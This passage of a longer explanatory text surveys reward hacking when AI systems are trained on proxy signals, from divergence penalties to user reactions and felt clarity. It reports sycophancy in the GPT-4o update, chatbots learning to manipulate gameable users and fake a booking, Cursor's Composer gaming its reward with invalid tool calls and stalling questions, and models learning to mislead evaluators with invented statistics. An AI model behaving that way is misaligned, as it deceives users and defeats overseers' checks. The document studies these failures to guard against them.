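People's judgments can narrow the range further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes 2025 research showing that annotators favor conventional answers even when alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the bias is in the comparisons.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites evidence that imitating example answers preserves variety and that training on preferences reduces it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a study that found a large loss of variety during imitation. These results may depend on the models and on how the researchers measured variety. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces some of the sameness to the models as they were before either stage.

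Collapse isn't inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models produce more varied outputs than the texts they should resemble, and that further training on examples can correct both too much and too little variety. A hundred different stories are of little use if 90 of them are incoherent, so some measures of variety take quality into account. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* mentions evidence that models trained on preferences can score higher on such measures.

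The loss of variety may not matter much to a single reader. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an experiment in which help from AI made individual stories better but made the stories as a group more alike. Someone who reads one bedtime story to a child gets a better story and doesn't notice the similarity, but a publisher who buys 50 such stories will.

### Limiting how far training goes

The usual remedy is the penalty for divergence, which keeps the policy close to outputs that the reward model can score reliably. Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping early, because quality depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. For image generation, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that a penalty that adapts during training reduced the model's tendency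 to produce white backgrounds while keeping the reward high.

A strong penalty also prevents improvement. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths, and the weakest produced the best stories according to their large judge. The best Elo rating was about 1,120 with the weakest penalty and under 400 with the strongest. They didn't test low enough strengths to find where the penalty becomes too weak.

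Stopping Baldo and colleagues' storyteller early, when it was at its best, would have prevented a loss of about 4 points. But developers can't tell from the reward alone when to stop, so they need a separate measure of quality. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an experiment that split human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. The policy was trained against one reward model and tested with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first no longer carried over to the second. This method can detect errors peculiar to one reward model, but not a bias present in all the comparisons.

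Choi and colleagues try to forecast the improvement before training, using items that at least two people have rated. The forecast is

gain ≈ A√K + BK,

where K is again the divergence. A shows how closely the score follows people's ratings, and a negative B means that the improvement will start to level off. The forecasts beat simpler ones on summaries, translations and stories. But the researchers checked them only up to a K of 0.1, and merely choosing the better of two answers already gives a K of 0.19. The method says nothing about the strong optimization that produces "galactic" stories.

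### Adding rewards and penalties

Averaging several reward models can cancel out errors they don't share, but Hong and colleagues' results with HPS and Grounding DINO show that it can't fix a fault all of them miss. ArtifactReward helped because it measured something the others didn't.

Baldo and colleagues automated the search for such faults with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent stories with their scores and looks for recurring faults that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. Another model checks every new story against the list and takes off 0.5 points for each fault it finds. The method drops a penalty once the stories stop triggering it.

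With Dynalize, the storyteller peaked at 62.1 on EQ-Bench and finished at 60.5. Without it, the storyteller peaked at 58.9 and finished at 54.8. Dynalize works much like the rule against laughing emojis, except that no person has to spot the trick. The result is promising, but AI models found the faults, applied the penalties and graded the stories, so a mannerism that irritates people but doesn't bother AI judges could pass all three stages.

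Developers can also reward variety directly. *GARDO* (2025) does this for images, together with a modified divergence penalty, and reports less reward hacking and more diverse pictures. *PAST* (2026) still describes reward hacking in image training as unresolved. For text, *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) lists simpler options, such as choosing words more randomly or asking the model for a range of answers. CreativityNeuro adjusted models' weights, which made their answers only about 2 to 6 percent less repetitive on two creative tasks. But a variety score that counts different words would give a top score to a model that reused the same plot and changed only the setting.

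### Asking people again

New human comparisons can correct the reward model where its scores have become unreliable. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If developers train in k rounds and collect new comparisons before each one, the final quality should rise by

βd ln k.

With a β of 0.1 and a total d of 10, four rounds would add about 1.4 points more than one round. Adding another 1.4 points would take 16 rounds in total. These estimates assume that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances covered in each round add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test them.

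Updating the reward model without asking people seems to be less effective. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad habits that Dynalize had found, but training the storyteller against the new version still led to reward hacking, because the storyteller could develop bad habits that the retraining hadn't covered.

New comparisons need to come from people who see enough of the current model's work to notice repetition. A rater who reads two stories can choose the better one but can't know that the model has used the same opening line a thousand times. Developers could instead give each reader ten stories from the latest version and ten from an earlier one, vary the order between readers, and ask which author they would like to read more of. They should include both newcomers and people who already use the model, because only existing users can say whether the phrases it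 uses most have become tiresome.

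## Training on the reactions of a product's users

Users of a popular AI product see a great deal of a model's work. They bring requests they care about, read the answers for their own purposes, and sometimes click a heart or thumb icon. Collecting these reactions costs the company almost nothing and yields far more of them than any annotation project could. The reactions also cover situations that are hard to stage, such as writing a condolence letter, where an annotator can compare two drafts for style but only the sender knows whether one suits the family.

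### What a click leaves out

Very few users react to messages. On Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The hearts therefore reflect the taste of the people who click, and the company has to decide how to interpret the messages that get no heart.

A user who clicks a heart has also seen only one answer, so the click doesn't show that they would have liked another answer less. They may have been reacting to that answer, to the whole conversation, or to good news they were sharing. Play logs from game tests are just as ambiguous, but in a test the researcher can ask the player.

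Most clicks come within moments of reading an answer, so they record delight in the moment. Continued use takes days or weeks to observe. Endorsement is a person's later judgment that the time was well spent or that they want more of the same. A person can show one of these without another. A student may dislike every lesson with a strict piano teacher and be grateful ten years later, and someone who plays a game every night may wish they had never installed it.

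### Meta's heart emojis

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot on heart emojis, which Meta calls Love reactions. They wanted a signal that was clearly positive, common enough to learn from, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test that link, they checked whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for how much each had used the chatbot at the start. When the share of hearts among a user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 percent higher. The same difference in share went with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down.

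The researchers then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the probability that a message would get a heart. The Bradley-Terry method needs pairs of answers to the same request, which users don't provide, so the researchers trained P[Love] on single messages labeled 1 (heart) or 0 (no heart). As with pairs, the loss from a wrong prediction grows with the model's confidence. Because hearts are rare, they made messages with hearts 10 percent of the million training examples.

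To compare single labels with pairs, Han and colleagues took an existing set of paired comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3 percent less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, a version's average P[Love] score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried it. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well P[Love] predicts reactions once a chatbot is trained to increase it.

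For the main experiment, the researchers combined P[Love] with two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety model was necessary partly because users rarely give hearts to refusals, so P[Love] gave low scores even to appropriate refusals. The policy wrote four answers to each request, and training moved it toward the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on P[Love] varied. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

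| Weight on P[Love] | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The larger weight raised hearts by 28 percent, and the smaller one by 9.7 percent. The smaller gain is uncertain because its margin of error runs from under 1 percent to nearly 19 percent, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts. Helpfulness fell by about 4 percent with the smaller weight and 16 percent with the larger. The share of unsafe answers on a set of difficult requests rose from 11.4 percent to nearly 13 percent with both weights.

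The chatbot became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and gained the most hearts in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. With the larger weight, it also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. Han and colleagues found the probable cause in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye, so P[Love] scored goodbyes highly even though they weren't what made the conversations good.

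Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only with the larger weight, but the smaller weight also nearly tripled the share of messages containing "bye". Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The researchers suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should permit a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

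The experiment shows that a company can train a model to get more hearts, but it gives little evidence about whether people were more satisfied in the long run. Users may leave hearts and stay because they already like the chatbot, in which case getting more hearts from them wouldn't make them more likely to stay. Even if hearts did make people stay, the effect would be tiny. In the earlier analysis, 10 more percentage points went with 8 percent higher odds of staying, so the 0.028 points that the larger weight added would raise the odds by about 0.02 percent. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

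### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act impulsively.

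The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from training on users' reactions.

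Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live trial seemed to like it. But the company had no test for flattery in its release process. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model despite their concerns because of the positive signals from users.

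*The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that the new version, known internally as HH, had stood out from several candidates in the live trial. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, so HH did well on continued use as well as on delight in the moment. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. In Meta's experiment, training on hearts had instead made the model end conversations too soon.

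The two sources differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the *Times* is right, somebody at OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a problem and could have written a test for it.

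OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about a day. That version came from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that chief executive Sam Altman also considered it too sycophantic.

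OpenAI promised to let behavior and personality problems block a launch even when live trials look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an early test phase for volunteers. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" and would offer a choice of personalities.

OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than its predecessor. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. The number of daily users is easy to measure, but a company can raise it without making people more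 satisfied in the long run.

### How far to trust a feeling that something is off

The testers were right about this update, but we can't tell from one case how reliable they are. The story became public because the launch went badly. Companies have much less reason to publish cases where testers disliked a model that users then loved.

Suppose a company considers 100 updates, and 10 of them have a serious fault. Its testers feel that something is off about 8 of those 10, but also about 18 of the 90 sound ones, so they are right about 31 percent of the 26 updates they object to. Blocking all 26 would lose 18 good updates, while ignoring the testers would let through the 8 bad ones they noticed. It would be more sensible to delay each of the 26 for a few days and look for the cause of the feeling. In April 2025, asking GPT-4o to assess a batch of bad business plans would probably have been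 enough to find it.

Testers can notice things that a live trial misses because they have long conversations on many subjects and know how earlier versions behaved. They also have no stake in the business plans they submit, so praise is less likely to sway them. But testers are few, and those who helped create a model's old manner may object to any new one. A company could test their judgment by recording their verdicts before the trial results come in, then checking months later which were right.

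Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to put their savings into a soggy cereal cafe wants to know whether the cafe would work. If a flattering version encouraged them, they would be unlikely to endorse that encouragement once they understood that every plan got it. Some people did like the flattering versions, so a defender of live trials could say that OpenAI's testers were imposing their own taste, but that would be a good argument only if the sole question were how warm a chatbot should sound.

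### Harm aimed at the users who reward it

A model that flatters everybody is easy to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could also teach a model to mistreat only the users who reward it for doing so. Language models played all the users and gave the feedback, and another model wrote the users' backgrounds and opening messages.

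The model being trained was Llama-3-8B, which is small and had already been through safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and training made answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to using drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned an error. Within a few rounds, the therapist was encouraging drug use and the booking assistant was saying that the trip was booked.

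Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the therapist's users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It could recognize the gameable users because their backgrounds implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even without these cues.

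Such a small group is enough because the model gets more approval by treating its members differently from everyone else. Suppose 2 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only if the model encourages them to relapse, and the other 98 only if it doesn't. Encouraging everybody gets 2 thumbs-up, encouraging nobody gets 98, and encouraging just the two gets all 100. The model can get all 100 only if it can recognize those two users. Ordinary annotation carries less of this risk because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will grade its answer, whereas a conversation reveals a lot about a user, and a memory of past conversations reveals more.

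The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the therapist's harmful advice. It also raised the model's scores on standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings. But it learned to talk users out of traveling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behavior. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model's scores were no different from before training.

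Williams and colleagues decided in advance which simulated users would reward harm, so their study shows what training can do with such feedback but not how many real people would give it. Real users are also less consistent than simulated ones, which should make those who would reward harm harder to recognize. But the researchers used small models and a simple training method, and they expect stronger methods to make manipulation more effective.

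Ratings by real users provide some evidence that the problem isn't confined to simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could lead them to form false beliefs or hand over personal judgments and decisions to the AI. The exception was users who had already acted on the AI's suggestions and showed signs of regret, whose ratings were far below average. Some of them had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written, then said things like "it wasn't me".

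Those lower ratings suggest that some users would withdraw their approval if the company asked them later. But people can regret only the mistakes they discover. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings, and most expressed no regret. The comparison is also limited because each person rated a whole conversation and never saw how the AI might otherwise have replied.

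A reward model doesn't have to copy these reactions. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful dependence, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to pick the best. Picking from more answers neither noticeably raised nor lowered the share of picks that encouraged dependence. The reward model had learned to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may be why, unlike users' thumbs ratings, it didn't favor answers that encouraged dependence.

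### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies faced the same choice of signals long before chatbots existed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what people engage with with what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users. One set had the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which predicted behavior such as replying or lingering, chose for the person. The other had the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

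Overall, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets expressed more anger and made readers angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. That increase weakly matched readers' stated preferences for tweets in general, but conflicted with them for political tweets. Engagement is therefore some evidence of what people want, but a company needs to check it separately for each kind of content.

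Asking people what they value has its own drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues kept only the ten tweets each person said they valued most, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. People may also say they want what they think they ought to want. Someone who asks for documentaries in a survey may have more fun with a silly game. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults in the United States designed news feeds for imagined people with particular values. The paper recommends ranking by stated preferences as a complement to ranking by engagement.

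### Astrocade and the signal for fun

Astrocade, a free website where people make games with AI and play one another's, collects this kind of data about games. *AI-Generated Games Platform Already Has 10 Million Monthly Users* (Zwiezen, 2026) reports that the site's audience doubled in four months. Astrocade's chief executive, Amir Sadeghian, says it can train models to generate fun because it has an "end-to-end signal all the way to fun".

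In *How Analytics Are Transforming Game Creation on Astrocade*, Astrocade (2026) says that users publish thousands of games a day. Astrocade immediately shows each new game to a random sample of players, then ranks it by their reactions, including median playtime. A game that fails to hold players in its first day or two may disappear from the listings. Creators can see how many people played for at least 30 seconds, how many left within 10 seconds, and how many stayed for more than 10 minutes.

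This is a larger playtest than the studios behind *Halo* could run, and nobody is paid to keep playing. But playtime depends on more than fun. Astrocade says that people who leave in the first 10 seconds have usually run into a slow download. Median playtime can also undervalue a game that a minority loves. If six of ten players leave a strange puzzle after 20 seconds and the other four play for 15 minutes, its median playtime is 20 seconds, so it would rank below a bland game that everyone plays for 90 seconds. A model trained mainly on median playtime would learn to make the bland game, though Astrocade uses many other factors and may correct for this.

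Zwiezen calls the results slop. The most popular games include many *Minecraft* clones, copies of Roblox hits and games with copyrighted characters, all with AI-generated artwork. Some have had millions of plays. The games can be both slop and popular, because a derivative, carelessly made game can still be fun for a few minutes. Sadeghian's claim is harder to accept, because players scroll through the games in an endless feed and may spend a long evening on the site as much because of the feed as because of any game in it. Astrocade also pays creators more for popular games, which gives them a reason to copy games that are already popular.

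Astrocade presents games as an alternative to platforms designed around doomscrolling, and says its own are "Built not to provoke, but to inspire." It could test whether players agree by showing a random sample of them the games they had tried the day before and asking which they were glad to have played. It could also give some of them a plain search box instead of the feed, to see which games they looked for. A model trained on those answers would still be learning from a proxy, but one much closer than playtime to what players endorse.

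### Signals that arrive later

AI companies still use reactions from their users. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model that reflected user feedback. The update was meant to improve tone, relevance and conversational flow, where problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". Such feedback could influence a model through a training reward or through employees who read users' complaints.

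Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model, checks the new version on a set of tests and releases it, as often as every five hours. Because the cycle is short, the responses nearly always concern the current model, which avoids training on faults that only older versions had. In live trials, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

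Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. The training originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a garbled command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so the failures didn't count. Later, it began asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures. They noticed the second when the number of edits fell, and changed the reward.

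One argument for training on real users is that they make it harder for a model to cheat than a simulated test does, because people trying to get work done don't readily accept work that fails. This is convincing for code, since a programmer finds out when a program doesn't run and removes the edit. It is less convincing for flattery, which ChatGPT's users rewarded in a live trial.

An edit that the programmer keeps is also better evidence than a heart reaction, since they have had time to try it and change their mind. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect this to take longer as models work alone for longer and users return every few hours to judge finished work. There would then be fewer reactions to learn from, but each would be more informative. For a novel or a long game, a company could likewise wait until people finish or give up, and count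 both groups.

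## Explanations that feel clear and explanations that are understood

People who give an explanation a thumbs-up have usually just read it and haven't tried to use it, so they may think they understand it when they don't. A researcher can check by giving them a test, but can't check a player's enjoyment that way. Developers can also train on the test results.

### The feeling and the ability

The sense of understanding is the feeling that an explanation makes sense and that one could use it, while understanding is the ability to use it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the two are often disconnected.

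Here are two explanations of why the Moon has phases. The short one is that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, and we see more or less of the lit half as the Moon circles the Earth. In the other, readers stand in a dark room with one lamp, hold an orange at arm's length and turn slowly on the spot. Before each quarter turn, they guess how much of the orange's lit side they will see.

A researcher could test whether readers understand an explanation of the Moon's phases by asking them which side of a half moon is lit when it is high in the sky at sunset (the west side, facing the Sun). The researcher could also ask them to apply the explanation to a new case, such as how the Earth would look from the Moon, or to find the error in the claim that the Earth's shadow causes the phases. Readers could answer similar questions a month later.

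Suppose 100 people read each explanation, rate its clarity from 1 to 5 and answer ten such questions, with these made-up results:

| Explanation | Felt clarity | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 4.6 | 5 |
| Orange and lamp | 3.8 | 7 |

The summary feels clearer because it is easy to read, while people using the orange keep finding that they guessed wrong. A reward model trained on the clarity ratings would score the summary higher. The comparison also depends on the test, since both groups might do equally well if the only question were "What causes the phases?"

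### Overrating what one can explain

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) provide the best-known evidence that people overrate their understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the mechanisms than before. This overrating, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was larger for mechanisms than for facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

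*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Someone who has closed thousands of zippers may never have wondered what the slider does to the teeth. AI could add to this confusion because, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests, people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

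Both ratings reflect how well people feel they understand, so the fall between them doesn't measure how much they understood. Failing to explain a zipper may also make people more modest in general. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining even an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion.

### Learning more and feeling it less

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared how much students felt they had learned with how they scored on a test. They randomly split 149 students from two introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups. In a class on static equilibrium, one group tried to solve problems together before the instructor gave the solutions, while the other heard a polished lecture with the same slides, handouts and solutions. The groups swapped methods in the next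 class, on fluids.

After each class, students rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test written by someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials. Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than students in the lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow bell curves, a random student from the lecture would report learning more than a random student from the active class about 65 percent of the time, but would score lower on the test about 63 percent of the time. A reward model trained on these students' ratings would usually score the less effective class higher.

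The main reason seems to be fluency, or how smoothly an explanation goes. Students who considered the instructor effective, which they took to mean clear and well organized, reported learning more. Once Deslauriers and colleagues accounted for how effective students considered the instructor, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed, and 16 found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students who knew more physics beforehand were somewhat better at judging how much they had learned.

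Students' sense of how much they have learned isn't always misleading. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that medical students may be better judges of their learning because they have more experience of studying. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a result similar to Harvard's. In active classes, 67.5 percent of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in lecture-based ones, but the students weren't randomly assigned to classes. The Harvard tests were given right after class, so they don't show what students remembered a month later.

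### Preferred explanations and missed errors

An explanation of an AI system's advice should help people decide when to follow it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 percent of the time. For half the plates, the explanation showed four similar plates, and for the other half, it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

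Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63 percent preferred the ingredient lists, 65 percent trusted them more and 68 percent found them more helpful. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either kind. When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63 percent of the time with similar plates and 48 percent of the time with ingredient lists. The average score over all 24 plates hardly shows this difference, because most of the advice was right. Researchers have to include enough wrong advice to find out whether an explanation helps people catch errors.

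Ratings of understanding were somewhat informative. People felt they understood the AI slightly better with an explanation than without one, and they also answered more questions correctly (74 percent against 68 percent). But the ratings didn't differ between the two kinds of explanation, even though one kind left people more likely to follow bad advice.

In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide instead of judging the food themselves. This time most preferred the similar plates, and they predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both kinds of explanation. Preferences may have changed because predicting the AI's decisions forces people to study its explanations, while people judging food can ignore them. So even an objective test can miss a problem if it measures the wrong ability.

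### When training makes wrong answers convincing

Training on approval can make this problem worse, because it rewards a convincing explanation whether or not the answer is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model chose between two answers to each question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

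For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. This imitated their evaluators, who mostly ran a few simple tests of their own. After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program.

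| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved of more outputs, but the models were correct only slightly more often. Before training, the model that answered questions sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. The other model's programs became harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

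The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in the three minutes allowed, so the result applies best to readers who can't check everything. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, which requires knowing the right answers. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Later evidence from a real product also suggests that people can approve of a conversation and still misunderstand the subject. In 2026, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that had apparently led them to adopt false beliefs. The researchers didn't test whether training on those ratings would make a model more misleading.

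### Choosing models by how quickly people can follow them

Developers can reward an explanation for what it enables people to do, instead of asking whether it seems clear. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, looked for accurate models whose outputs people could predict quickly. Most of their models were decision trees, which work like flow charts. A tree might classify a mushroom as edible or poisonous based on its smell and then its color.

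The researchers trained 500 decision trees for each task and kept only the accurate ones, which for the mushroom task meant at least 95 percent accuracy. They then showed people a tree and a case, asked what the tree would predict, and timed the answers. A tree's score was a maximum time minus the average response time. For example, if the maximum is 60 seconds and people take 20 on average, the score is 40.

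Testing every tree on people would have taken too long, so software estimated the response time for untested trees from the results for similar ones. It picked the next tree to test by looking for the lowest value of

estimated time − κ × uncertainty.

This works like the exploration bonus for untried game levels, except that lower times are better. After ten rounds, the response times had fallen. Practice explained little of the drop, since one person who repeated the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster.

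Different features made trees quick to follow in different tasks. The search selected trees with few branches and short paths for classifying mushrooms, but trees that used few facts about each person for predicting incomes. No single formula for simplicity would have selected both kinds of tree. In simulations, Lage and colleagues also found that measuring the right quality on a few cases could work better than measuring a poor proxy accurately.

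The participants were machine learning researchers. In a pilot with online workers, response times varied too much between people for the method to be worthwhile. Lage and colleagues recommend testing models with the people who will use them. Those tests should probably include finding the model's errors, since people in the food study predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation but caught its mistakes better with one than with the other.

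### Solutions that are easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions in which errors are easy to find, a quality they call legibility. When they instead rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school math problems, it solved more of them, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

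The alternative method trains two models in several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, practices writing solutions. Its instructions tell it to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful solution earns a reward if it is correct and convinces the verifier, and a sneaky one if it is incorrect and convinces the verifier.
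3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, and the prover practices against it.

Suppose the verifier scores a solution 1.5 points above the average for that problem. If the prover was supposed to be helpful, it earns 1.5 if the solution is correct and loses 1.5 if it isn't. For a sneaky prover, the signs are reversed. Any solution with a below-average score earns −1.

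By the end of training, contractors could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the model's solutions before training, and the model solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest avoiding it by letting a model reason in one text and prove its answer in another.

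Training an AI model (the prover) to write solutions that a smaller model (the verifier) could check more easily also made them easier for people to check, even though no person supplied a reward during training. This worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but less legible. The method also produces a "sneaky" prover whose errors seemed to become harder for people to spot, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have had flaws.

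The experiment used problems with known answers and measured whether people could check solutions. It did not measure whether they enjoyed reading the solutions or could solve another problem afterward.

### Tutors rewarded for what learners do next

A tutor should help learners do better later, without the tutor, but few studies check this. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring, not all of which set out to measure learning. Most evaluated teaching quality, but only ten measured how much people learned, and only one of those tested whether people could recall the material later or use it in a new setting.

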